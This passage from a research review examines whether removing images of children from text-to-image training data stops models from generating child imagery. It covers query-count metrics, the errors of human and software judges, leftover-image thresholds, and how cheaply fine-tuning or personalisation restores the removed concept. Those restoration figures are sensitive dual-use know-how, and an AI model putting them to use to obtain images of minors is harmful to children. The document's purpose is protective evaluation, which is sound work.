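A standard quality score showed little sign of it. The score measures how far a model's images, taken together, are from real images with the same descriptions. Creţu and colleagues computed it on four sets of test images for each pair of models, and only two of the eight comparisons showed a significant change, in both cases a slight decline for the CC3M model. But an average over thousands of descriptions can hide a large change in a few of them, so they looked at three concepts that often appear alongside children: "playground", "mother" and "woman". They generated 50 images of each concept with every model and had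 people rate them.

Filtering degraded images of playgrounds most. For the filtered LAION-Face model, raters' confidence that an image showed a playground fell by 2.3 points on the seven-point scale, about as much as their confidence that an image showed a child wearing glasses. For the CC3M model, their confidence in playgrounds did not fall significantly. The models probably differ because LAION-Face contains only pictures with faces. The faces in playground pictures mostly belong to children, so the filter would have removed nearly all of those pictures. More than half of CC3M's images contain no people, so many pictures of empty playgrounds probably survived.

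For "mother", unfiltered models often drew a woman with a baby, as Koltermann reports, and in the filtered models the babies disappeared. Raters were more confident that the filtered CC3M model's pictures showed an adult woman, perhaps because a woman alone is simpler to draw than a woman holding a child. But the women looked older, by about 12 years for CC3M and 9 for LAION-Face. The filter probably removed pictures of young mothers more often than pictures of older ones, since young mothers are usually photographed with their small children, and the model then learned what a mother looks like from the pictures that remained.

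The filtered LAION-Face model also produced more paintings and dolls and fewer photographs. The odds that a rater saw a "mother" picture as a painting or doll were 3.7 times higher than for the unfiltered model, and about twice as high for "woman". Filtering didn't make it harder to get a picture of a woman from either model.

Most of the deleted images contained no child, so some of this damage might have come from false alarms. To check, Creţu and colleagues trained another model on each collection, using detectors that raised fewer false alarms. For LAION-Face, the new detector cut wrongly flagged images from 18.1 to 7.8 percent and still found 86.1 percent of the children, only slightly fewer than before. The mothers were no longer significantly older, and pictures of women were no longer significantly more stylised. However, pictures of mothers were still significantly more stylised,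 and playgrounds were still much harder to generate.

On CC3M, the gentler filter did more harm than the original. Playground images became significantly worse, which had not happened with the original filter, pictures of mothers became more stylised, and the mothers still looked about 14 years too old. It is unclear why deleting fewer images would hurt playgrounds. The two filters deleted different images, which might explain the result, but so might ordinary variation between training runs. The researchers trained only one model with each filter, so it isn't possible to tell which explanation is right. The drop for playgrounds on LAION-Face is more convincing because it is large and appeared with both filters.

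Creţu and colleagues expect models trained on larger collections to lose less ability, because more images of playgrounds would remain after filtering. They don't expect larger collections to correct the skew in how the model depicts mothers. If the filter removes images of young mothers more often than images of older ones, the mothers in the remaining images will be too old on average, however many images remain.

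### Whether a larger dataset makes recovery easier

Commercial developers train on billions of images, hundreds of times as many as CC3M contains. Creţu and colleagues infer that a filtered concept gets easier to recover as the collection grows, because the same detector misses more images. Their two collections fit that pattern: LAION-Face is 15 times the size of CC3M, and the model trained on its filtered version had a lower Q (9) than the model trained on filtered CC3M (12). Each value is based on 900 images, so the difference is unlikely to be sampling error.

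But size is only one of the things that distinguish the two collections:

- **Subject.** Every LAION-Face image contains a face, so the model gets far more practice at drawing people of any age.
- **Accuracy of the filter.** It missed twice as large a share of the children in LAION-Face. Had it been as accurate there as on CC3M, about 250,000 child images would have remained instead of 519,000.
- **Captions.** Those in CC3M are cleaned and simplified, with names replaced by general words such as "actor". Those in LAION-Face are mostly as they appeared on the web.
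- **Length of training.** The LAION-Face models processed about 205 million images in training, counting repeats, and the CC3M models about 42 million.

Any of these could explain a difference of three queries. Noisy captions would presumably make learning harder, but the other three favour the LAION-Face model. A cleaner test would be to train models on samples of different sizes from a single collection, with the same filter and the same amount of training.

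The low resolution adds another uncertainty. At 256 by 256 pixels, the denoising network works on a grid of only 32 by 32 cells, and a child in the background may cover just one or two of them. A commercial model trained at a higher resolution could learn more from the same leftover picture. But developers usually discard small and poor images as they raise the resolution, which would remove some of the leftovers, and users may expect more of a sharp picture than of a blurry one. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

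The inference also depends on whether a model learns from the number of leftover images or from their share of the collection. A detector that misses 6 percent of children leaves the same share behind in a collection of any size, but a thousand times as many images in a collection a thousand times larger. If the number matters, filtering will work worse for commercial models than it did in this experiment, whereas if the share matters, size alone gives the user no advantage. From CC3M to LAION-Face, the number rose about 53-fold and the share about 3.5-fold, so either explanation would predict the lower Q.

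## Deciding whether an image counts as a success

In the last step of the security game, someone has to judge the image, and a face that looks fifteen to one person may look twenty to another. The Q of 12 for the filtered CC3M model therefore depends on who judged its images and how sure they had to be to count one as a success.

### The raters and their scale

Creţu and colleagues recruited 1,135 English-speaking adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person saw 12 images, all from the same experiment, so nobody could rate a filtered model's images lower by comparing them with the unfiltered model's. The researchers described the task as general image annotation and mentioned only at the end that some of the images might be AI-generated. At least three people rated each image, with an average of five raters per image.

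The raters scored each image on a scale from −3 (very confident that it does not show a child wearing glasses) to 3 (very confident that it does). To calculate r, the researchers counted a rating of 1 ("slightly confident") or higher as a success and everything else as a failure.

To choose the number of images, the researchers simulated studies of different sizes, using labels that three people had given to a small batch. For most experiments, 100 images with three ratings each would be enough to detect small-to-medium effects, but prompting the filtered models from the hand-built list required 900 images.

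The comparisons between models used the whole scale. A filtered model might simply draw worse pictures, and people may be less sure about a bad picture whatever it shows. Raters therefore also scored each image's quality, realism and creepiness, and said whether it looked like a photograph of a person, a doll or an artwork. The researchers put all of this into a linear regression:

confidence = baseline + effect of the experiment + effects of quality, realism, creepiness and style + the rater's own tendency.

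For CC3M, the fitted confidence falls from about 1.4 for the unfiltered model to about −1 for the filtered one. A one-point change in quality, realism or creepiness moves confidence by less than 0.06 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, so poor pictures don't explain the drop. Adjusting for these factors doesn't affect Q, which comes from the unadjusted ratings.

### Stricter cut-offs and other ways of counting

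The cut-off is generous, since a slightly confident rating counts as much as a very confident one. Suppose only ratings of 2 and 3 counted, and this lowered r for the filtered CC3M model from 0.23 to 0.15. Q would rise from 12 to 19, or to 29 if r fell to 0.10. The unfiltered model's r would probably fall less, because raters were surer about its pictures. A drop from 0.78 to 0.70 would raise its Q only from 2 to 3. A stricter cut-off would therefore probably make the filter look more effective, although 29 queries at 10 seconds each still take less than five minutes.

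Creţu and colleagues also averaged individual ratings instead of reaching one verdict per image. Their r is the probability that a randomly chosen rater accepts a randomly chosen image, and it doesn't measure how much the raters agreed. Suppose five people rate every image and the average is 0.23. If all five accept the same 23 percent of the images and reject the rest, a majority vote also gives a Q of 12. If three of the five accept 38 percent of the images and nobody accepts the others, the majority accepts 38 percent and Q is 7. If only two of the five accept 57.5 percent of the images, no image wins a majority and Q is infinite.

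Averaging seems the better choice here, because a person misusing a model doesn't need a majority to agree that an image is acceptable. But that person's standards stay the same from one query to the next. If half of all users would accept 35 percent of the images and the other half 11 percent, the average is again 0.23, but the lenient users need 7 queries and the strict ones 26.

### Older faces and more stylised pictures

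A yes-or-no count treats pictures of a six-year-old and a seventeen-year-old as equal successes. Creţu and colleagues asked raters to estimate the age of the youngest person in each image, and the filtered models' successes showed much older children. The table gives the average estimated age in years for successes only.

| Model and method | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, prompt list | 7.6 | 7.4 |
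| Filtered, prompt list | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Filtered, automated search | 14.6 | 13.9 |
| Filtered, then trained further on images of children | 11.3 | 9.9 |

With quality and style held constant, children in the filtered models' images looked 7.9 years older for CC3M and 7.3 years older for LAION-Face when the researchers used the prompt list. Further training on images of children narrowed the difference to about three years.

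These averages probably understate the change, because the table leaves out estimates of 18 or over. A rater who thought the person was twenty, for example, would not have counted the image as a success. Since every estimate in the table is below 18, an average of 15 means that many of the successes are close to that limit.

Such pictures have at least two possible explanations. The detector may miss older teenagers more often than toddlers, so the children left in the training data would tend to be older too. Or the model may be drawing young-looking adults whom some raters take for seventeen. In the second case, the count includes successes that don't require the model to have learned what a child looks like.

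The style of the pictures changed less consistently. For CC3M, the odds of a stylised picture (an artwork or a doll) were about 2.5 times higher with the automated search than for the unfiltered model, and about five times higher after further training. For LAION-Face, the clear change was in prompts that asked for realism, where filtering made the odds of a stylised picture about 2.6 times higher.

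Whether this protects children depends on what users want. Creţu and colleagues cite research showing that offenders differ in the ages they prefer, and other work suggesting that some may choose fictional styles to avoid legal consequences.

Stricter requirements raise Q, and the increase can be much larger for the filtered model. Suppose that 15 percent of the filtered model's successes look younger than 12, compared with 90 percent of the unfiltered model's (both figures are invented). If only those images count, r falls from 0.23 to 0.0345 for the filtered model, raising Q from 12 to 86, and from 0.78 to 0.70 for the unfiltered model, raising Q from 2 to 3. The gap grows from 10 queries to 83. The filter looks far more effective than under the looser definition, but 86 queries take only about 14 minutes.

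Creţu and colleagues think the right definition of success is unsettled. "Sexual conduct" is ambiguous, and their raters disagreed even about "a child wearing glasses". Creţu and colleagues suggest that preventing CSAM in absolute terms may not be a decidable goal, and that developers should instead aim to stop a model from producing images that offenders would find useful. Defining that goal would require knowing which properties matter to offenders, so they call for studies of the material in current collections.

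A drawback of their proposal is that the United States definition of CSAM covers everyone under 18. A model that produced only pictures of older teenagers could be useless to many offenders and still generate illegal images. A developer would therefore have reason to report two figures, one for any apparent minor and one for the narrower target.

### Software as the judge

Paying people to rate images limits a study to a few thousand images. Software can classify millions, but r then includes its errors.

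Age estimators are the obvious choice for a concept defined by age, but an error of a few years can put an older teenager on the wrong side of the age cutoff. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), a review of methods for checking users' ages, cites tests by the US standards institute NIST in which the best algorithms of 2024 misjudged teenagers' ages by three to five years on average.

 

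The errors are also systematic. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) reports that its estimator overestimated the ages of younger people and underestimated those of older people, with the crossover between 30 and 40. An estimator with that bias will mistake some sixteen-year-olds for adults. Since the filtered models' successes mostly show teenagers, while the unfiltered model's show younger children, the estimator would miss more of the filtered models' successes and so exaggerate the filter's effect.

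*Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age?* (2025) compares the ages requested in prompts with the ages that software estimated from the resulting portraits. For requested ages of 10 to 19, one pairing of generator and estimator was off by 4.8 years on average. Some of that error may come from the generator, which doesn't always draw the age requested.

Other estimators sort faces into age bands. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) checked a widely used one, FairFace. It chose the right band for 86 percent of faces in a collection without children or adolescents, but for only 73 percent on average once they included two collections that had them. Most mistakes were off by one band, which is tolerable in a survey of how models depict age groups but can mean mistaking a child for an adult or the reverse. FairFace also puts ages 10 to 19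 in a single band. Creţu and colleagues counted that whole band as children when they tested FairFace as a child detector, so a correctly classified nineteen-year-old became a false alarm.

Better test data for age estimators would help, but *Facial Age Estimation* (2025) notes that access to large collections of faces around the legal age limits is highly restricted because many of the faces belong to children. Uncertainty in age estimates also affects *Systematic Analysis of the Unintentional CSAM-Generation-Potential of Text-to-Image Models*, which relied on age estimators to audit released models.

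Image-question models can identify a child without a visible face, but their answers depend on how the question is worded. When Creţu and colleagues added a definition of "child" to their question, the model found 84.2 percent of the child images in CC3M, down from 87.9 percent, and false alarms fell from 10.9 to 7.7 percent. When they kept the original question and replaced the language model inside the image-question model, false alarms fell to 6.6 percent and it found almost as many child images as before.

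For everyday objects, researchers often use a concept classifier or an object detector. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) used a detector to look for ten kinds of animals and vehicles. It found the requested one in 96.1 percent of an unedited model's images, so it evidently misses few of them. But that figure is little help in estimating false alarms, which matter most once a model has almost stopped producing the object.

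An image-question model accepted every image that the automated search on the filtered models returned, but only about 30 percent of human ratings for CC3M and 35 percent for LAION-Face counted as successes. The search picks one image from about 200 candidates, which favours images that the model wrongly accepts, so the model and people probably agree less here than they would on ordinary images.

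### How judge errors change Q

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The sensitivity s is the share of true successes that the judge accepts, and the false positive rate f is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. If the true success rate is r, the measured rate is

r′ = s × r + f × (1 − r).

If a judge has 90 percent sensitivity and a 5 percent false positive rate, a true r of 0.23 is measured as 0.207 + 0.0385 = 0.2455, which lowers Q from 12 to 11. The misses alone would have raised Q to 13 and the false positives alone would have lowered it to 10, so the two errors largely cancel.

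Now suppose the model never shows the concept. The true r is zero and the true Q is infinite, but the judge still accepts 5 percent of the images, so the measured Q is 59. As long as the judge accepts true successes more often than failures, the measured rate can't fall below f, so no model can appear harder to misuse than this one.

The next table applies the formula to four detectors that Creţu and colleagues tested on LAION-Face photographs. The last two columns are calculated from the detectors' error rates.

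| Judge | Children found | Others wrongly flagged | Q if the model never shows a child | Q if the true r is 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiVOLO (faces and bodies) | 59.1% | 1.3% | 229 | 19 |
| cvut_003 (faces) | 75.9% | 1.9% | 157 | 15 |
| LLaVA-7B (answers questions) | 80.2% | 3.0% | 99 | 13 |
| Amazon Rekognition (faces) | 86.1% | 7.1% | 41 | 11 |

All four would show that a model with r = 0.23 is easy to misuse, but none could distinguish a model with a Q of 10,000 from one that never draws a child. These error rates come from web photographs of people of all ages and may well be worse on generated pictures of older teenagers.

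A tester who knows s and f can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

r = (r′ − f) / (s − f).

This works well when r is large. When r is small, the answer depends on a tiny difference between r′ and f, and f is itself an estimate. Rekognition's 7.1 percent comes from 1,748 photographs, so the real figure could easily be between 5.9 and 8.3 percent. If a tester measured a rate of 7.1 percent, the true r could be anywhere from zero to 1.5 percent, and Q anywhere from 199 to infinity.

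A very low measured rate limits how high the judge's false positive rate can be, because false positives count toward the measured rate. Kale and colleagues report a detection rate of only about 0.1 percent in one setting of their experiment on blond hair and eyeglasses, so false positives can't have been much more common than that on those images. But false positives could account for all of the 0.1 percent, in which case the model never combined the two attributes in that setting.

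Testers can get past the limit by having people check every image that the software accepts. For a Q of 63 million, the 20-year example, even MiVOLO's false-alarm rate of 1.3 percent would leave about 819,000 false alarms to review. Reviewing them would take about 16,000 hours at the pace of the Prolific raters, who took 14 minutes over 12 images, though a single yes-or-no question would go faster. The reviewers would still miss any successes that the software rejected. With MiVOLO's sensitivity of 59 percent, a run of n queries without a confirmed success would certify a Q of only about 0.59n, so testers would need about 107 million queries to certify a Q of 63 million.

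## How many leftover images are enough to keep a concept available

The filter that Creţu and colleagues used missed about 9,800 pictures of children in CC3M and 519,000 in LAION-Face, and both filtered models could still generate a child wearing glasses. A better detector would miss fewer pictures, but to learn how few are too few for a model to produce the concept, researchers have to vary the number of leftover images and test what the model can still produce.

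### Eyeglasses and hair colour

Kale and colleagues did this with the CelebA faces. Each training set contained 4,000 pictures of people with one hair colour and no eyeglasses, plus between 64 and 4,000 pictures of people with another hair colour and eyeglasses. (Eyeglasses represent the partly filtered concept here, but they represented the unfiltered part in the study by Creţu and colleagues.) The models had 295 million parameters, produced images of 128 by 128 pixels, and were trained for 700 passes over the data.

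The first test measured how often the model generated blond people in eyeglasses. The researchers generated images with either no instruction or an average of the class labels, and kept whichever rate was higher. With 750 eyeglasses pictures in the training data, the rate was about 0.1 percent. With 1,000, it was 1.5 percent, about fifteen times as high.

The second test used black hair and a sampling procedure that steers the model more strongly towards the combination. This time 64 eyeglasses pictures were enough for a rate of about 9 percent, and 250 gave 27 percent.

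| Test | Eyeglasses pictures | Success rate | Q | Time at 10 seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, plain sampling | 750 | 0.1% | 2,995 | 8.3 hours |
| Blond hair, plain sampling | 1,000 | 1.5% | 199 | 33 minutes |
| Black hair, stronger sampling | 64 | 9% | 32 | 5 minutes |
| Black hair, stronger sampling | 250 | 27% | 10 | under 2 minutes |

Kale and colleagues say the first test measures propensity, or what the model tends to do, and the second measures capability, or what it can do. Propensity matters to a developer who worries about harmful images turning up by accident. Capability is the better guide to misuse, because someone who wants the combination will steer the model towards it. The filter looks far worse on the capability test, but the two tests used different hair colours, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the sampling.

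The second test doesn't show much of a threshold either, since roughly four times as many images gave three times the success rate.

### Why the ability to combine can appear suddenly

Kale and colleagues compare their sharp rise with one that Okawa, Lubana and colleagues reported in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023). Okawa's team trained small models on drawings of large or small, red or blue circles and triangles. They withheld some combinations from training, then asked the models to generate them.

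Their accuracy measure multiplies the probabilities that the shape, colour and size are each right, so one low probability keeps the product low. The models learned colour last, so accuracy on small blue triangles stayed poor for most of training and then rose sharply. Averaging the three probabilities would have made progress look smooth.

Okawa and colleagues describe this with a toy model. Suppose a combination needs n separate abilities, and at each training step the model has probability p of acquiring any one it still lacks. The chance that it has all of them after t steps is

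(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

The part inside the outer brackets is the same expression as the chance of at least one success in t queries. If p is 0.01, doubling training from 50 to 100 steps raises the chance of having one particular ability from 39 to 63 percent. The chance of having three rises from 6 to 25 percent, which looks much more sudden.

They also added between 0 and 300 examples of one kind of drawing to the training set and checked which combinations the model could then produce. About ten large blue circles were enough for the model to start changing colours. Changing shapes took more examples, and the ability appeared only above a critical number. Combinations absent from the training data needed more examples than those present in it, so at some intermediate numbers of examples a model could reproduce combinations it had seen but could not yet form new ones.

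A filter would have to aim for that range. Okawa and colleagues argue that it is impossible to remove every image of a sensitive concept from a large collection, but that this may not be necessary if fewer images remain than the critical number. They also warn that their findings don't transfer directly to large models.

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, offer a possible reason why colour would need ten examples and shape more. They found that models learn a concept faster when changing it makes a bigger difference to the image. For example, increasing the contrast between red and blue made colour quicker to learn. If that holds more widely, each concept has its own critical number of examples.

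Park and colleagues also found that a model can acquire an ability before ordinary prompts can elicit it. Partway through training, prompts for an unseen combination produced something close to a combination from the training data, but intervening on the model's internal representations produced the right image. The gap resembles the one between Kale's two tests. A number of leftover images that looks safe under ordinary prompting may therefore still be enough to keep the concept available.

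More recent experiments suggest that counting images may not be enough. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) argues that the earlier toy settings covered combinations of attributes more densely than real data do. In its experiments, models got worse at producing unseen combinations as more were withheld from training, especially when the task involved spatial relations. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports that the number of distinct combinations in the training data matters more than the number of images.

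A model would probably learn more about children from 300 leftover pictures in 300 different settings than from 300 pictures by one school photographer. Web images are varied, and the ones a detector misses are likely to be varied too, which makes filtering less effective at removing the concept.

### Imitation thresholds in large models

The most direct way to find how many images are enough to keep a concept available in a large model would be to train the model repeatedly with different numbers of images of that concept. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated that this would cost about $10 million for a single concept with 100,000 images. To avoid this cost, they used already trained models and compared many concepts that appear different numbers of times in the training data.

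The researchers tested three versions of Stable Diffusion on four lists of 400 concepts: celebrities, politicians, classical art styles and modern art styles. For each name, they counted the training pictures whose captions mentioned it, then used recognition software to discard those that didn't show the person or style. On average, only 60 percent of the pictures did show them. They then generated 1,000 images per name and measured how closely these resembled the training pictures. After sorting the names by number of pictures, they used a statistical procedure to find the first point at which the average resemblance jumped, which they call the imitation threshold.

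| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical styles | Modern styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

These numbers come from the paper's first version, which summarises them as 200 to 600 images. The published version, *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2025), gives 200 to 700.

To check the software, 15 people rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities, half of them below the threshold and half above. Their judgments of whether the model had captured the person agreed with the threshold 82.5 percent of the time.

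The method makes three assumptions. The first is that concepts on a list are interchangeable, so the result for a politician with 300 pictures is what another politician's result would have been with 300. The second is that nothing else affects both the number of pictures and the resemblance. The third is that every picture of a concept contributes equally.

The third assumption is the weakest, as Verma and colleagues acknowledge. The model drew one celebrity badly even though the data had 706 pictures of her, well above the threshold, but she was alone in only six of them. Politicians, who are alone in their pictures about twice as often as celebrities, also had lower thresholds. The children that a detector misses may often be small, partly hidden or in a crowd, so the model could well learn less from a leftover picture than from a portrait. Creţu and colleagues suggest studying which pictures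 of children contribute to the ability, so that detectors can target those.

A count can also be too low if it misses other names for the concept. The actress Thandiwe Newton seemed to have only 172 pictures, yet the model drew her fairly well. Another 12,177 pictures had captions with an older spelling of her first name. A concept as broad as "child" has far more names than any actress, so a count could miss them more easily.

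Treating an imitation threshold as a safety limit is also a problem because the threshold marks a jump in *average* resemblance, which rare successes barely affect. If only 1 percent of the generated images of a person below the threshold were good likenesses, Q would be 299, or about 50 minutes of work at 10 seconds per query.

### The number of leftovers or their share

These thresholds are all numbers of images, but a concept's availability may depend instead on the share of the collection those images make up. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, tested the effects of number and share separately for unsafe images, a broad category that includes violence, weapons and nudity. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on collections of different sizes with different shares of unsafe images, then used software to judge 10,000 images generated by each version.

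| Training images | Unsafe images among them | Share | Outputs judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |

With the same 96,000 unsafe images, the model trained on the smaller collection was clearly less safe. When the share of unsafe images was fixed, having eight times as many made no significant difference, and training for twice as long didn't raise the rate of unsafe outputs. If images of children behave like unsafe images, a detector that works on a million images should work about as well on a billion.

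However, the smallest non-zero number of unsafe images Friedrich and colleagues used was 1,200, so they never tested the range of a few hundred where Verma and colleagues report the jump.

Removing every flagged image also left a good deal of unsafe output. Prompts meant to provoke such output had a success rate of 29.2 percent when 9.6 percent of the training images were unsafe and 18.3 percent when none were, which raises Q only from 9 to 15. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the model composes unsafe scenes from individually safe pictures. Nudity and sexual content were most strongly linked to the training data, while hate and self-harm, which depend more on context, showed no clear link. A child is a concrete visual subject, so leftover pictures probably matter more for children than for "unsafe" images as a whole.

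Stable Diffusion 2.1 trained on a collection about 2.5 times as large as the one used for earlier versions. Its imitation thresholds should be unchanged if only the number of images of a concept matters, and about 2.5 times as high if only the share of the collection showing that concept matters. They are 1.2 to 1.7 times as high, which is between the two predictions. But the versions also use different text encoders, which Verma and colleagues think explains the difference.

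Percentages from small experiments can't be applied directly to large models. Kale's 64 eyeglasses pictures made up 1.6 percent of the training set, while the 364 pictures at the celebrity threshold made up about one in every six million training images.

### The detection rate a filter would need

Kale and colleagues conclude that partial cleaning may work, "though the bar is high", because models still produced the combination about a tenth of the time with 64 pictures. Creţu and colleagues found that current detectors leave enough pictures for the concept to survive. These findings are compatible because the 9,800 leftovers in CC3M are more than twice the largest number Kale and colleagues tried, and 14 times the top of the range in the published imitation study. Creţu and colleagues also allow that imperfect detectors might one day remove enough images to make misuse by prompting impossible.

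How good would such a detector have to be? If a collection contains C pictures of children and the detector finds a share s of them, (1 − s) × C remain. To leave no more than T, the detector needs

s ≥ 1 − T/C.

The table applies this to the two collections and to a hypothetical collection of two billion images, 7 percent of which show a child, the same share as in CC3M.

| Collection | Pictures of children | Detection rate to leave 700 | Detection rate to leave 200 |
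|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 161,000 | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| LAION-Face | 4.1 million | 99.98% | 99.995% |
| Two billion images | 140 million | 99.9995% | 99.9999% |

On CC3M, the detector missed one child picture in 16. It would have to miss no more than one in 230 to 800, which is a big improvement but not an absurd one. In a dataset of two billion images, it could miss no more than one in 200,000 to 700,000.

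Combining detectors has limited benefit. If five detectors as good as the one used on CC3M made independent mistakes, they would miss about one child picture in a million, but they would also wrongly flag 88 percent of the pictures of people that show no child. In practice, their mistakes would overlap and they would miss more, since a child with a hidden face is hard for all of them to detect.

Nobody could confirm such a rate with today's test data either. Even if a detector found all 1,675 pictures of children in the CC3M test set, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it misses fewer than about 0.18 percent of such pictures. That miss rate could leave up to 290 of them in CC3M, which is within the range of the thresholds, and 250,000 in the two-billion-image collection.

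People disagree about some pictures, and a developer would have to delete those as well. The CC3M test set had 63 of them per 10,000 pictures of people. At that rate, two billion images would include about five million.

The requirement is much looser if what matters is the share of remaining images that show children. A detector would need to find about 98.7 percent of the images of children to reduce that share to 0.1 percent, whatever the size of the collection. But no experiment has shown that 0.1 percent is low enough. Children made up an estimated 0.6 percent of the filtered CC3M data, and Q was still only 12.

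### Why the thresholds may not carry over

A threshold of a few hundred images is a guess when applied to children in a commercial model, and the true number could be higher or lower.

A large model may need fewer leftover images than the small models in these experiments. The small models were trained from scratch, whereas a large model has already been trained on images of millions of adults and may need only a few examples to learn how children differ from them. Verma's celebrity experiments partly test this, since the models had already learned faces in general, but recognising one individual requires finer detail than recognising a child.

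Other differences suggest that a filtered model would need more images. Kale's models trained on each eyeglasses picture 700 times, while the filtered CC3M model trained on each leftover about 25 times and the LAION-Face model about 8 times. CelebA pictures are also tidy portraits with reliable labels. In Creţu's collections, the filter deleted every image whose caption contained a word on its list, so the leftovers' captions never use those words. The model has to connect "child" with the leftover pictures through whatever similarity the text encoder provides.

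Model size may matter less than one would expect. When Friedrich and colleagues tripled their model's size to 3.6 billion parameters, the rate of unsafe output fell only from 16.6 to 16.3 percent with no unsafe training images, and from 20.6 to 19.7 percent when 1.2 percent of the training images were unsafe.

The experiments also differ in what they withheld. Kale's models never trained on the full combination, but some of the children that Creţu's detector missed may have been wearing glasses. If 2 percent of them were, the CC3M model trained on about 200 examples of children wearing glasses, the combination it was supposed to compose. Part of its success rate could then come from those direct examples, and composition alone could require more leftover images than its low Q suggests.

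## The cost of restoring a concept by further training

The thresholds for leftover images concern images that a developer fails to delete. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can also restore a removed concept by fine-tuning the model on pictures of it. The released model's Q is then a poor measure of how hard the concept is to obtain, because the user can query the fine-tuned model instead.

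Researchers measure the effort of fine-tuning in example images, training steps (each step is one adjustment of the weights), minutes and computing power, and they measure the result by Q for the altered model. No single measure is enough, because minutes depend on the machine, one step may process a single example or thousands, and quick fine-tuning achieves little if Q is still 10,000 afterwards. Unlike querying, fine-tuning has to be done only once, and anyone who copies the resulting adapter can skip it.

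A filtered model would meet the standard that Creţu and colleagues set for open-weight models only if restoring the concept by fine-tuning took almost as much effort as the original training.

### Fine-tuning the filtered models

Creţu and colleagues fine-tuned each of their filtered models on 1,000 pictures of children. They did not select for children wearing glasses, so the model still had to combine the two concepts mostly on its own. The fine-tuning took 16 minutes on one graphics processor. That is roughly 0.06 percent of the about 480 processor-hours used to train the LAION-Face model, ignoring differences between the processors.

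After fine-tuning, the CC3M model needed one more query than its unfiltered baseline, and the LAION-Face model needed the same number as its baseline. Filtering had raised the number of queries from baselines of 2 or 3 to 12 and 9, so fine-tuning undid nearly all of the increase.

Sixteen minutes of fine-tuning and three queries at 10 seconds each add up to 990 seconds, which is longer than twelve queries take on the unaltered model. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't save any time on a first image, but it does cap the protection that a better filter could give. Any increase in Q for direct prompting beyond 99 would be wasted against a user who can fine-tune the model. (This assumes that fine-tuning works as well on a better-filtered model.)

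Q is a coarse measure at success rates this high. It is 3 for any rate from about 63 to 77 percent, and each fine-tuned model's rate comes from only 100 images. If 70 of them succeed, the true Q could be anything from 2 to 4. An unchanged Q on LAION-Face therefore doesn't mean the model recovered completely.

The raters' confidence suggests that recovery was incomplete, which Q does not show. On the seven-point scale, raters were still 0.9 points less sure that they were seeing a child in glasses when the image came from the fine-tuned CC3M model rather than the unfiltered one, down from 2.4 points before fine-tuning. For LAION-Face, the difference fell from 2.1 points to 0.4. Fine-tuning therefore closed about 60 percent of the gap for CC3M and 80 percent for LAION-Face. The remaining age gap of about three years also points to an incomplete recovery.

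It isn't clear why a gap remains. A thousand pictures is far fewer than the 161,000 or more that the unfiltered CC3M model trained on, and may not cover the full range of ages. Creţu and colleagues tried only one number of pictures, and nobody has measured how recovery varies with that number. Sixteen minutes of training was enough to bring Q back to within one query of the baseline, but that may not be the minimum.

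### Adapting a model to one person

Personalisation is fine-tuning that teaches a model to draw one particular person. It adds a label to the target in the security game, because the child in glasses must also be that person.

Creţu and colleagues tested this with three young actors who became famous after the training data was collected, and first checked that the models couldn't draw them by name. Each adaptation took 36 minutes. Five team members rated the images, because the researchers did not think it ethical to show them to strangers without the actors' consent. The raters' confidence that an image showed a child wearing glasses, or that it showed the right person, did not differ significantly between filtered and unfiltered models.

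The lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that filtering had no effect, because each model produced just ten images of each actor. For CC3M, filtering lowered confidence in a child wearing glasses by an estimated 0.36 points, with a 95 percent interval from a drop of 0.8 to a rise of 0.1. For LAION-Face, it raised confidence by an estimated 0.39 points, with an interval from a drop of 0.2 to a rise of 1.0. Filtering may therefore still have had some effect on the CC3M model, but apparently far less than the 2.4-point drop it caused with direct prompting. The true uncertainty is probably wider than these intervals, since three actors can't represent everyone.

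The unfiltered models may also have been poor at likenesses. The fitted confidence that their images showed the right person was slightly below zero, the midpoint of the scale, though with a very wide margin of error. If neither the filtered nor the unfiltered models could capture a face well, comparing them would have had little chance of detecting an effect of filtering on likeness.

Still, the result is unsurprising. Personalisation trains the model on examples of the one person the user wants, which makes the general examples of children that the filter removed much less necessary.

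### A concept the model had never seen

Perhaps fine-tuning worked so quickly because it strengthened what the filtered models had already learned from the pictures of children that the filter missed. A perfect filter would leave no such pictures, and restoring the concept might then take far more training.

No detector is good enough to build such a model for the concept of children, so Creţu and colleagues used a concept that couldn't have been in the training data. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, a publicly released model, with Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that appeared in November 2022, after the model was trained. None of the model's three networks could have learned the character, so in that respect the test is stricter than the main experiments.

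The researchers first prompted the unaltered model with the character's name and with 20 written descriptions, trying each five times. None of the resulting images, at least 100 in all, showed the character. They then fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of the character and asked for images of it wearing glasses. Of 100 attempts, 87 succeeded.

The name itself could have helped, because "gatito" is Spanish for a small cat. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with the letters of the name scrambled, the model learned the character but didn't reliably combine it with glasses. After more extensive fine-tuning it did, in 85 of 100 images. The margin of error on both figures is about 7 points, so they are effectively the same, and both give a Q of 2. (One member of the team judged all the images, without the panel of raters that the main experiments used.)

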